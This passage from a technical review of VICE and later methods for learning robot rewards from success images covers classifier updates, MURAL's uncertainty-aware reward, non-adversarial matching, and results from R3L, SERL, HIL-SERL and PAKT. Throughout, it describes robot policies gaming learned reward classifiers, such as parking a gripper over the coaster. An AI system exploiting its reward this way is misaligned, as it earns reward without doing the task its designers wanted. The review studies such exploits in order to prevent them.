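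This is a large effect from a change in labels alone. But the remedy depends on checking the model's final answer against the expert's. VICE has no such check, because a robot that could already tell whether the mug was on the coaster wouldn't need to learn a reward from photographs. The closest substitute is to occasionally ask the user whether the robot has succeeded. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of correcting wrong labels from the benefit of having the model's style in both the positive and negative examples.

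### Stale negatives from the replay buffer

Off-policy VICE takes its negatives from the replay buffer without reweighting them, so most of them come from earlier policies. One drawback is that the classifier responds slowly to new exploits. Suppose the buffer holds 50,000 old states, and in the next 1,000 steps the policy holds its gripper over the coaster 600 times. This exploit makes up 60 per cent of the policy's current behavior but only 1.2 per cent of the buffer. Singh and colleagues typically gave the classifier ten updates per 1,000 steps, with 256 images in each. If half of those images are negatives, the classifier trains on about 15 images of the new exploit in that time. With negatives from the current policy alone, it would train on nearly 770.

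On the other hand, old negatives keep the classifier from forgetting past exploits, as in AIRL. Fanconi and colleagues also use buffers for stability, keeping the 50 most recent batches. This gives the classifier a broader set of examples than the latest solutions alone but drops the oldest ones.

Neither paper measures how much the missing weights hurt performance, or compares buffers of different sizes. The off-policy method worked in Singh's simulations, so unweighted negatives don't prevent learning. It's less clear how much of the variation between seeds comes from the unweighted negatives.

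### A reward that changes under the value function

An off-policy algorithm also learns a value function, which predicts future reward. When the classifier changes, the algorithm can immediately recompute the reward of every stored state, as Singh and colleagues do. The value function takes longer to update, because each value depends on its estimates for later states.

Suppose the parked gripper receives a reward of −0.03 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the value of staying there forever is −3. The classifier then learns to recognise the exploit, and the reward drops to −3 per step. The correct value is now −300, but each full round of value updates closes only 1 per cent of the remaining gap. After 100 rounds, the estimate is still about −191. Until the estimates catch up, the policy is still partly based on the old reward.

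The value function never settles if the classifier changes too fast, but the policy has time to exploit a classifier that changes too slowly. Singh and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates per 1,000 steps and found that more updates weren't always better. Ten worked well for every method on every task except VICE with queries on door opening, where five was slightly better.

Fanconi and colleagues corrected the opposite imbalance. They point out that with one classifier update for each policy update, the classifier lags behind and its reward becomes noisy and easy to exploit. They therefore train the classifier alone for 250 steps, then update it three times for every policy update. They also use the replay buffers described above and clip each reward to a fixed range so that one extreme score can't dominate an update.

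Clipping is the only one of these measures for which a separate test is reported, and it made little difference. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 52 to 58 per cent across six settings, and training without clipping reached 58. All of these runs used the extra classifier updates and the buffers, so the test doesn't show how much those contributed.

Some models were affected far more than others by whether the reward scored each solution once, at the end, or scored every token (a word or part of a word). A model with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8 per cent on GSM8K with a single score but only 38.4 per cent with a score for every token, compared with 70.1 per cent from imitating the expert solutions. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the classifier's mistakes. But a newer model with 4 billion parameters did almost equally well either way, at 90.4 and 89.6 per cent.

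Their training curves also show why this kind of failure is hard to notice. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems did not. In others, the classifier's accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, which in theory means that the policy has matched the expert, but the model had not improved at the task. Someone training a robot with VICE sees the same two curves and needs to watch the robot to tell whether it has improved.

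To speed up learning, Hu and colleagues drew half of each training batch from earlier tasks. The new task's classifier would have given nearly all of that older data a negligible reward, so for data from other objects they froze the rewards that each earlier task's own classifier had assigned, and let only the rewards for the current object change.

### Keeping the policy near the last one

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, deal with the changing reward mathematically. A classifier compares the examples with one particular policy, so its reward can become invalid if the policy moves far in a single update. Their solution adds a penalty for departing from the previous policy $\tilde\pi$. For states and actions, the new policy $\pi$ maximises the average of

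$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s,a)}+\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

In the earlier example, the policy placed the mug on the left half of the coaster nine times in ten, and one large update overshot the even split among the examples. The log-odds were −0.59 for left and 1.61 for right. If choosing a side is a single action, the second term adds $\log 0.9=-0.11$ to left and $\log 0.1=-2.30$ to right, so both total −0.69. Because the totals are equal and the last term rewards variety, the best policy is an even split, and one large update reaches it exactly.

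In longer tasks, the objective only bounds the KL divergence, but Arenz and Neumann prove that any policy that improves the bound also reduces the divergence, however large the update. They also show that AIRL already optimises this objective, because the $\log\pi$ in its reward changes with the policy as it is updated. The 2018 form of VICE uses AIRL's discriminator, so the result should also apply to the ALL query when the entropy weight is 1 and the examples include actions.

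The guarantee assumes an optimal classifier, so it doesn't cover a classifier that memorizes its examples, learns from wrong labels or gets too few updates. It also concerns a divergence that is infinite for every policy when all the examples show finished tasks (see the section on imitation). The useful part for VICE is the practical advice to limit how much the policy changes before the classifier adapts.

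### Misleading local optima

Even a smooth, stable reward can lead the agent to the wrong place, as in the corridor bent into a U. One of MURAL's mazes, a spiral, has the same problem, because the agent can stand just across a wall from the goal, where every route to the goal first leads away from it.

Li and colleagues found that the reward learned by VICE favored states whose x and y coordinates were close to those of the success examples, and the agent got stuck beside a wall. Some methods seemed to make progress when measured by distance, even though the agent was stuck. Fresh negatives should eventually lower the classifier's score beside the wall, but a smooth classifier can't easily do this without also lowering the score of the nearby goal.

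Tuning VICE probably made this worse. Li and colleagues tried it with and without mixup and weight decay on each task. For both mazes, they chose a version with weight decay, the same kind of smoothing that had produced misleading peaks in their pictures. Without it, they would probably have gotten the flat reward.

### MURAL's uncertain classifier

MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier with one that stays undecided about unfamiliar states. It uses a principle called conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML). To score a state, the program adds it to the training data as a success, retrains the classifier, and notes the probability $p_1$ that the retrained classifier gives to success. It then does the same with the state labelled as a failure and notes the probability $p_0$ of failure. The reward is

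$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}$$

If the state resembles nothing in the data, the classifier can easily fit either label, so both probabilities are near 1 and the reward is near 0.5. If the state resembles many known failures, one extra success label barely changes the classifier, so $p_1$ is small and so is the reward.

The result is exact if the classifier has a separate parameter for every state. Suppose a state appears $G$ times among the success examples and $N$ times among the policy's visits. Adding it once more as a success gives $p_1=(G+1)/(N+G+1)$. Adding it as a failure gives $p_0=(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. The reward is therefore

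$$r(s)=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

| Among the examples ($G$) | Visits ($N$) | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An ordinary classifier gives a success probability of 0 to any visited state that isn't among the examples, however often the agent has been there. With conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML), the reward falls gradually with each visit, so the agent has a reason to leave states it has visited often and try new ones. The reward is also the probability itself rather than its logarithm, so it can't fall towards minus infinity.

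The last row shows that CNML still counts successes as negatives. A goal that the policy has visited as often as it appears in the examples scores no higher than an unseen state. MURAL limits this problem by training on equal numbers of examples and visited states. If there is only one goal state, this keeps its score from falling below 0.5.

Exact CNML is too slow because it retrains the network twice for every state it scores. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, or more than four hours for every 1,000 steps of practice. They instead use meta-learning, which trains the starting weights so that a single update comes close to the fully retrained answer. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state. In the mazes, 1,000 steps took 39 seconds, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary classifier.

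### How MURAL performed

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with 150 success examples for each and five random seeds. Two were mazes, one zigzag and one spiral. In three more, a robot arm had to push a puck, open a door, or pick up a ball and raise it high above the table. In the last two, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze and a robot hand had to move an object on a table.

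MURAL did better on every task than VICE, VICE plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, a method that learns how many steps apart two states are, and several general exploration methods. It also matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. The MURAL paper gives these results as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

In the ball task, the ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary, while MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the target height, even though the robot had never lifted the ball that high. In the maze, MURAL explored selectively. By the end of training it had visited only about 70 per cent of the possible states, mostly those that brought it closer to the goal.

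Two ablations support this explanation. In one, Li and colleagues removed the success examples from the CNML classifier, so it rewarded only novelty, and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward. This did poorly, so seeking novelty isn't enough. In the other, they kept the single update but skipped the meta-learning, which also made performance much worse.

MURAL and VICE were also tested in a scrambled version of the zigzag maze. The maze was divided into a 16 by 16 grid and the coordinates were shuffled, so that neighbouring places no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL still solved it in most runs, as the count formula predicts, and VICE did not. But MURAL did better in the original maze, where similar coordinates usually mean nearby places, so it benefits from both exploration and the slope of the reward.

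These are the most thorough tests of any remedy in this section, but every task gave the agent positions, angles or similar measurements instead of camera images. With images, two unfamiliar views may differ only in a shadow, and a classifier that rewards unfamiliarity could lead the robot to look for new shadows.

### Matching distributions without an adversary

A more radical answer is to remove the contest between the two networks. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, learn from demonstrations without actions by estimating probabilities directly. Their reward is the average, over possible next states $s'$, of

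$$\log\mu_E(s'\mid s)-\log p(s'\mid s,a)+\log\pi'(a\mid s',s)$$

The first term is high when the expert often makes the same transition. The second subtracts how predictable the transition is, given the robot's action. The third comes from a model that infers the action from the states before and after the transition. Each term needs its own density model, a network that estimates how probable something is. Training the policy and fitting the third model both lower the same KL divergence, so neither step undoes the other's progress.

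The main benefit is that a lower divergence means a closer match to the expert, at least if the density models are accurate, so a user can tell from the loss which version of the policy to keep. In adversarial training, a good score can come from either a good policy or a weak classifier.

Boborzi and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running tasks, choosing each method's best policy without looking at the true reward. The two adversarial methods produced policies that varied widely in quality. The new method was more consistent and did at least as well, except on two of the robots when it had few demonstrations. When the researchers used the true reward to choose the policies instead, the adversarial methods were more competitive, which means that much of the new method's advantage comes from knowing when to stop training.

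The method also has limitations for VICE's users. With few demonstrations, the model of the expert can overfit, so Boborzi and colleagues add noise to the states and reduce it during training. They also stop the log-probabilities from falling below −15, so all very unlikely transitions count as equally bad. The most important limitation is that the method needs pairs of successive states from an expert, which separate photographs of finished tasks don't provide.

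A density model of single images could avoid that last requirement, but it would give almost every view of an unfinished task the same minimum score, so the reward would be flat again. The expert's model also stays fixed once training begins, so a policy that found an image wrongly scored as likely could keep exploiting it, as it would with a fixed classifier.

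## Physical robots: what VICE achieved and what replaced it

The 2018 version of VICE needed too many samples to be practical on a physical robot. Its runs on Ant and Pusher each used 10 million. When Singh and colleagues trained a real arm to push a mug the following year, training took about 6,200 steps over 90 minutes. At that pace, 10 million steps would take about 100 days.

The 2018 method was on-policy, so it discarded each batch of experience after using it. Singh and colleagues switched to soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Soft actor-critic maximises reward plus entropy, the objective derived in part one. The classifier took its negative examples from the same buffer, and the policy supplied actions for the user's photographs, which didn't include any.

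### Why the robot asks about its highest-scoring state

They also added the questions described in the last section, in which the program asks the user about the state the classifier scored highest.

A common rule for choosing which examples a person should label is to ask about the one the classifier is least sure of, where its output is nearest 0.5. Singh and colleagues write that this rule didn't work very well, though they give no figures. (Their introduction describes the questions as based on uncertainty, but their algorithm uses the highest score.)

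They give two reasons for asking about the state with the highest score. First, the reward doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it isn't wrongly high in places the policy can reach. Suppose the classifier gives 0.97 to a state with the gripper parked over the coaster and 0.5 to one with the mug halfway across the table. The uncertainty rule selects the mug state for labeling, although the policy is moving toward the parked-gripper state. Second, failures are far more common than successes. Most uncertain states are failures, so asking about them uses up the user's time without finding new successes.

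Singh and colleagues also tested the questions without VICE. In that version, the classifier changes only when the user answers, and a "no" adds a new negative example. VICE already has that example as a negative, so the first reason applies mainly when the questions are used without VICE.

### Three simulated tasks

In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to complete three tasks using only a 48 by 48 pixel colour image. The first was to push a mug to within 3 cm of a target. The second was to catch a cabinet door's handle with a hook and open the door to 45 degrees. The third was to pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table.

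VICE with questions did best overall. Questions alone worked in only some of the pushing runs. They did about as well as VICE alone on the door and slightly worse than it on the ball.

The true success signal did surprisingly badly. Both it and the fixed classifier failed in all runs but one on the door task and in most runs on the ball task. This supports the 2018 finding that a perfect success detector can be a worse reward than VICE's classifier if the robot rarely succeeds by chance.

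### A mug, a cloth and a book

For the physical tests, Singh and colleagues used a Sawyer arm and 80 success photographs per task. The three tasks were pushing a mug fully onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and putting a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

| | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 6,200 steps, 1.5 hours | 25,000 steps, 4 hours | 19,000 steps, 3 hours |
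| Questions to the user | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VICE alone | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions alone | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the shelf, the robot usually chose the slot nearest to where the book started. The photographs showed books in both available slots, so the classifier accepted either.

The fixed classifier failed in all 30 trials, which is hard to attribute to chance, especially as it also did badly in simulation. The perfect scores are less precise than they look, because a policy with a true success rate of 74 per cent would still succeed in all ten trials of a test about once in 20 tests.

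Variation between training runs is a larger source of uncertainty. The ten trials test one trained policy, and the paper doesn't state how many times each method was trained on the real robot. In simulation, the random seed often determined whether VICE alone or questions alone worked, so a lucky or unlucky run could explain why questions alone did better on the mug and VICE alone did better on the book.

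VICE's complete failure on the real mug is surprising because it solved the simulated version in all five runs with only ten success images. The physical run may have been too short. It lasted 6,200 steps, a quarter of the interval between two questions in the simulated task, so VICE alone might have succeeded with more training.

The combined method also had more success examples than VICE alone, since every "yes" added one. Nobody tested VICE alone with 105 photographs instead of 80 photographs and 25 questions, so we can't tell whether the extra examples helped because there were more of them or because they showed the robot's own successes.

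The user had to answer a question every two to five minutes. Singh and colleagues describe the roughly 50 questions per run as "non-trivial" and note that each new task starts from scratch, although tasks have much in common.

### R3L: practice without resets

A person also had to reset the scene between attempts. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to eliminate this work. They used a robot hand with three fingers and nine joints. In one task it turned a valve to a given angle, and in the other it slid four beads along an abacus rod until there were two at each end. A person took 200 goal photographs per task in less than an hour, then left the robot to practise.

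Running VICE without resets didn't work. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues simulated a harder task in which the hand had to move a loose object to a target position and angle. They measured roughly how many samples each setup needed before the object was, on average, close to the target during training.

| Observation and reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, true reward | 200,000 | 500,000 |
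| Positions, VICE | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Images, true reward | 800,000 | not reached |
| Images, VICE | not reached | not reached |

So training was slower with VICE than with the true reward even when the policy observed positions directly, and VICE failed with images even when the scene was reset. VICE compared less favourably with the true reward here than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because this true reward rose with progress instead of only at success.

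Even the runs that met the target during training produced poor policies. Without resets, the object stayed near the goal once it got there, so the policy got little training elsewhere and did badly when tested from other starting positions. A perfectly correct reward would also keep the object at the goal, so the classifier didn't cause this problem. But the problem does show a limit of matching state distributions, because a policy that keeps the object at the goal can match the success photographs almost perfectly without being able to do the task from anywhere else.

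Zhu and colleagues' system, R3L, alternates between two policies. The first tries to reach the goal using the VICE reward. The second gets a reward only for reaching unfamiliar states, so it moves the object somewhere new, and the first policy then has to start from there. In simulation, R3L also trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers. With both the second policy and this network, R3L was the only method that solved all three simulated tasks.

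The experiments on the physical hand left out the image compression. The resulting policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while those trained with VICE alone failed from most. One task took about 5 hours of practice and the other about 17, though the paper's captions are inconsistent about which was which. Both methods used the same kind of classifier, so the improvement came from the second policy. VICE contributed a usable reward from photographs while the robot practised unattended.

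### MEDAL++ and REBOOT

In MEDAL++, Sharma and colleagues replaced the random disturbances with a policy that learns to undo the task. A Franka Panda arm practised four tasks from camera images, including hanging a cloth on a hook, covering a bowl with a cloth and inserting a peg. Before training, a person recorded a small set of demonstrations of doing and undoing each task.

The program uses the last few images of each of these demonstrations as the success examples, or positives, for a VICE classifier, so nobody has to photograph the finished task separately. A second adversarial classifier, whose positives are the earlier images from the same demonstrations, trains the policy that undoes the task. This policy therefore learns to return the scene to states the expert passed through.

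Sharma and colleagues had full demonstrations, so they could have used GAIL, which also matches the expert's actions. They chose VICE because the best actions for a person operating the arm remotely may not be the best for a neural network. For example, a large image-processing network takes time to produce each action, and this delay can make the expert's timing unsuitable. VICE lets the robot use different actions as long as it reaches similar final states.

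The policy's training objective still includes a term that rewards it for copying the expert's actions, which helps with exploration. Unlike in GAIL, copying is a separate objective whose weight the designer can set, and the actions aren't part of the learned reward.

They preferred VICE to a frozen classifier because it needs no collected failures and is harder to exploit. After practice, the robot's success rate was 30 to 70 per cent higher than that of a policy that only copied the demonstrations. This gain reflects the whole system, including the practice, the undoing policy and several changes to the learning algorithm, so it doesn't show how a frozen classifier would have done in the same system.

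REBOOT, Hu and colleagues' 2023 system for turning objects with a robot hand, also used VICE. By then, VICE was one part of larger systems, and most of the new work went into resets and data reuse.

### SERL: VICE as an unused option

Several of the researchers behind these systems then worked on *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training physical robots. SERL offers three kinds of reward: a hand-written formula, a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures, and VICE.

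But they didn't use VICE in any of their three main tasks. For inserting a component into a circuit board, they could write a reward from the gripper's position, because the gripper held the component rigidly. For routing a cable through a clip and moving an object between two bins, they used an ordinary binary classifier. The paper doesn't explain this choice.

The robot did much better than the earlier systems. With 20 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in all 100 trials of each. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 for the cable and 105 for the bins, where the robot had to learn two policies. Researchers at another university set up the package for a peg insertion task and also got 100 successes in 100 trials, after 19 minutes of training.

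### HIL-SERL: labelled failures and human corrections

A second system, HIL-SERL, uses a classifier that never changes during reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they train it:

1. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control and presses a button when it has succeeded. Images recorded at those moments become positives, and the rest become negatives.
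2. This usually gives about 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, and takes around five minutes.
3. If the classifier makes mistakes, the person records more examples of the cases it gets wrong and adds them to the training set.

The robot then gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, a person watches and can take control when the robot gets stuck or does something undesirable. The learning algorithm stores these corrections and uses them together with the demonstrations. The person intervenes less as the policy improves.

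The tasks included inserting a memory module into a computer motherboard, assembling parts of a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. On each of the twelve tasks that they trained separately, the final policy succeeded in 100 trials out of 100. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours, and the timing belt took 6. (For one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, a person judged each attempt instead of a classifier.)

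This seems to contradict the 2018 and 2019 results, in which policies exploited fixed classifiers. The HIL-SERL classifiers were also imperfect. The one for the memory module was 97 per cent accurate, and an attempt could last 100 steps. If each failure image independently had a 3 per cent chance of triggering a reward, a failed 100-step attempt would have about a 95 per cent chance of triggering at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in particular states, but accuracy alone doesn't explain why the reward worked.

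Two differences from the earlier baselines probably matter more. The negatives come from a person attempting the task, so they include many near misses, whereas the 2018 baseline took its negatives from random movement. The demonstrations and corrections also keep the policy in a small part of the state space. When Luo and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions as the robot learned to insert the memory module, the positions gathered into a funnel leading to the slot, mostly around the paths people had shown the robot.

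Singh and colleagues argued that a fixed classifier is safe only if its negative examples cover the entire state space. HIL-SERL suggests that covering the states the policy is likely to visit is enough. For a robot that a person guides and supervises, that region may be small enough to cover in a few minutes.

### PAKT and current practice

PAKT, which Johannsmeier and Narang published in September 2026, follows the HIL-SERL approach to rewards. For each task, they recorded about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images before training and then froze the classifier. They deliberately included failures that look like successes, such as a part inserted only partway, a part sitting unevenly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. They say these cases make the reward considerably more reliable, but they don't report results without them.

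The new parts of PAKT are its motion controller and a way for the operator to guide the arm by hand. In four insertion tasks, PAKT succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 85 to 100 per cent for HIL-SERL on the same robot. Both methods used the same kind of classifier, so the comparison doesn't test the reward.

Results for the same method can vary between laboratories. HIL-SERL's original policy inserted the memory module 100 times out of 100. In Johannsmeier and Narang's version of this task, HIL-SERL averaged 88 per cent success over five training runs. Their other three tasks had only one run per method, and a single operator provided all the demonstrations and corrections.

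We can't tell from one line of systems what most robotics laboratories do. Among the other work from 2026 discussed earlier, *CriticHack* studies policies trained on frozen visual reward models, while Tsao and colleagues still retrain a discriminator adversarially during learning. They add its output to a true success reward, so the discriminator guides the robot but doesn't define success.

### Why the classifier stopped changing

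The SERL and HIL-SERL papers don't compare VICE with the classifiers they use, so they don't show that VICE would have done worse. Comparing their success rates with those from 2019 can't show this either, because the tasks and robots differ and HIL-SERL added demonstrations, corrections, a pretrained image network, cameras on the robot's wrist, a better controller and a faster learning algorithm. Any of these additions could account for part of the improvement.

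In the HIL-SERL paper, Luo and colleagues explain that they chose a reward of 0 or 1 because shaping a reward by hand takes time, has to be redone for each task and is sometimes infeasible. They found the 0/1 reward effective when combined with demonstrations and corrections. They also point out that it makes the learning objective the probability of success, which is what the user cares about.

This argument is against hand-written shaping, and VICE's shaping is automatic, but the experiments suggest why automatic shaping also became less important. The table shows success rates for three tasks with different amounts of human help.

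| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The robot learned none of the tasks without help. Once a person had shown it how to reach the goal through demonstrations and corrections, it no longer needed a reward that rises along the way. Such a reward was probably a large part of VICE's advantage over the true success signal in the 2018 and 2019 experiments.

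The remaining explanations are inferences. The most straightforward is that labelled failures turned out to take little time to collect. VICE saves the user from collecting negatives, but collecting HIL-SERL's 1,000 negatives and 200 positives took about five minutes, while R3L's 200 goal photographs took up to an hour. When a person is already steering the robot to record demonstrations, pressing a button to label the images adds very little work.

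That person can also do part of what the adversarial classifier does, by recording any exploit they notice as a failure and retraining the classifier. This is slower than VICE's automatic updates, but it doesn't label the robot's real successes as failures.

A frozen classifier also keeps the reward fixed while the value function is being learned. SERL and HIL-SERL make many updates from stored data, and half of each training batch can come from demonstrations. Learned values adjust slowly when the reward changes, so a fixed reward probably makes fast training easier, although neither paper tests this.

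All of these explanations depend on having a person who can demonstrate the task and supervise the robot. R3L's hand practised without demonstrations or supervision, and a user working that way would still have to find the failures by some other means. HIL-SERL's zero scores without human help don't show whether VICE would do better there, because the robot may have failed by never reaching the goal. To find out, someone would have to run the same system twice, once with a frozen classifier and once with VICE.
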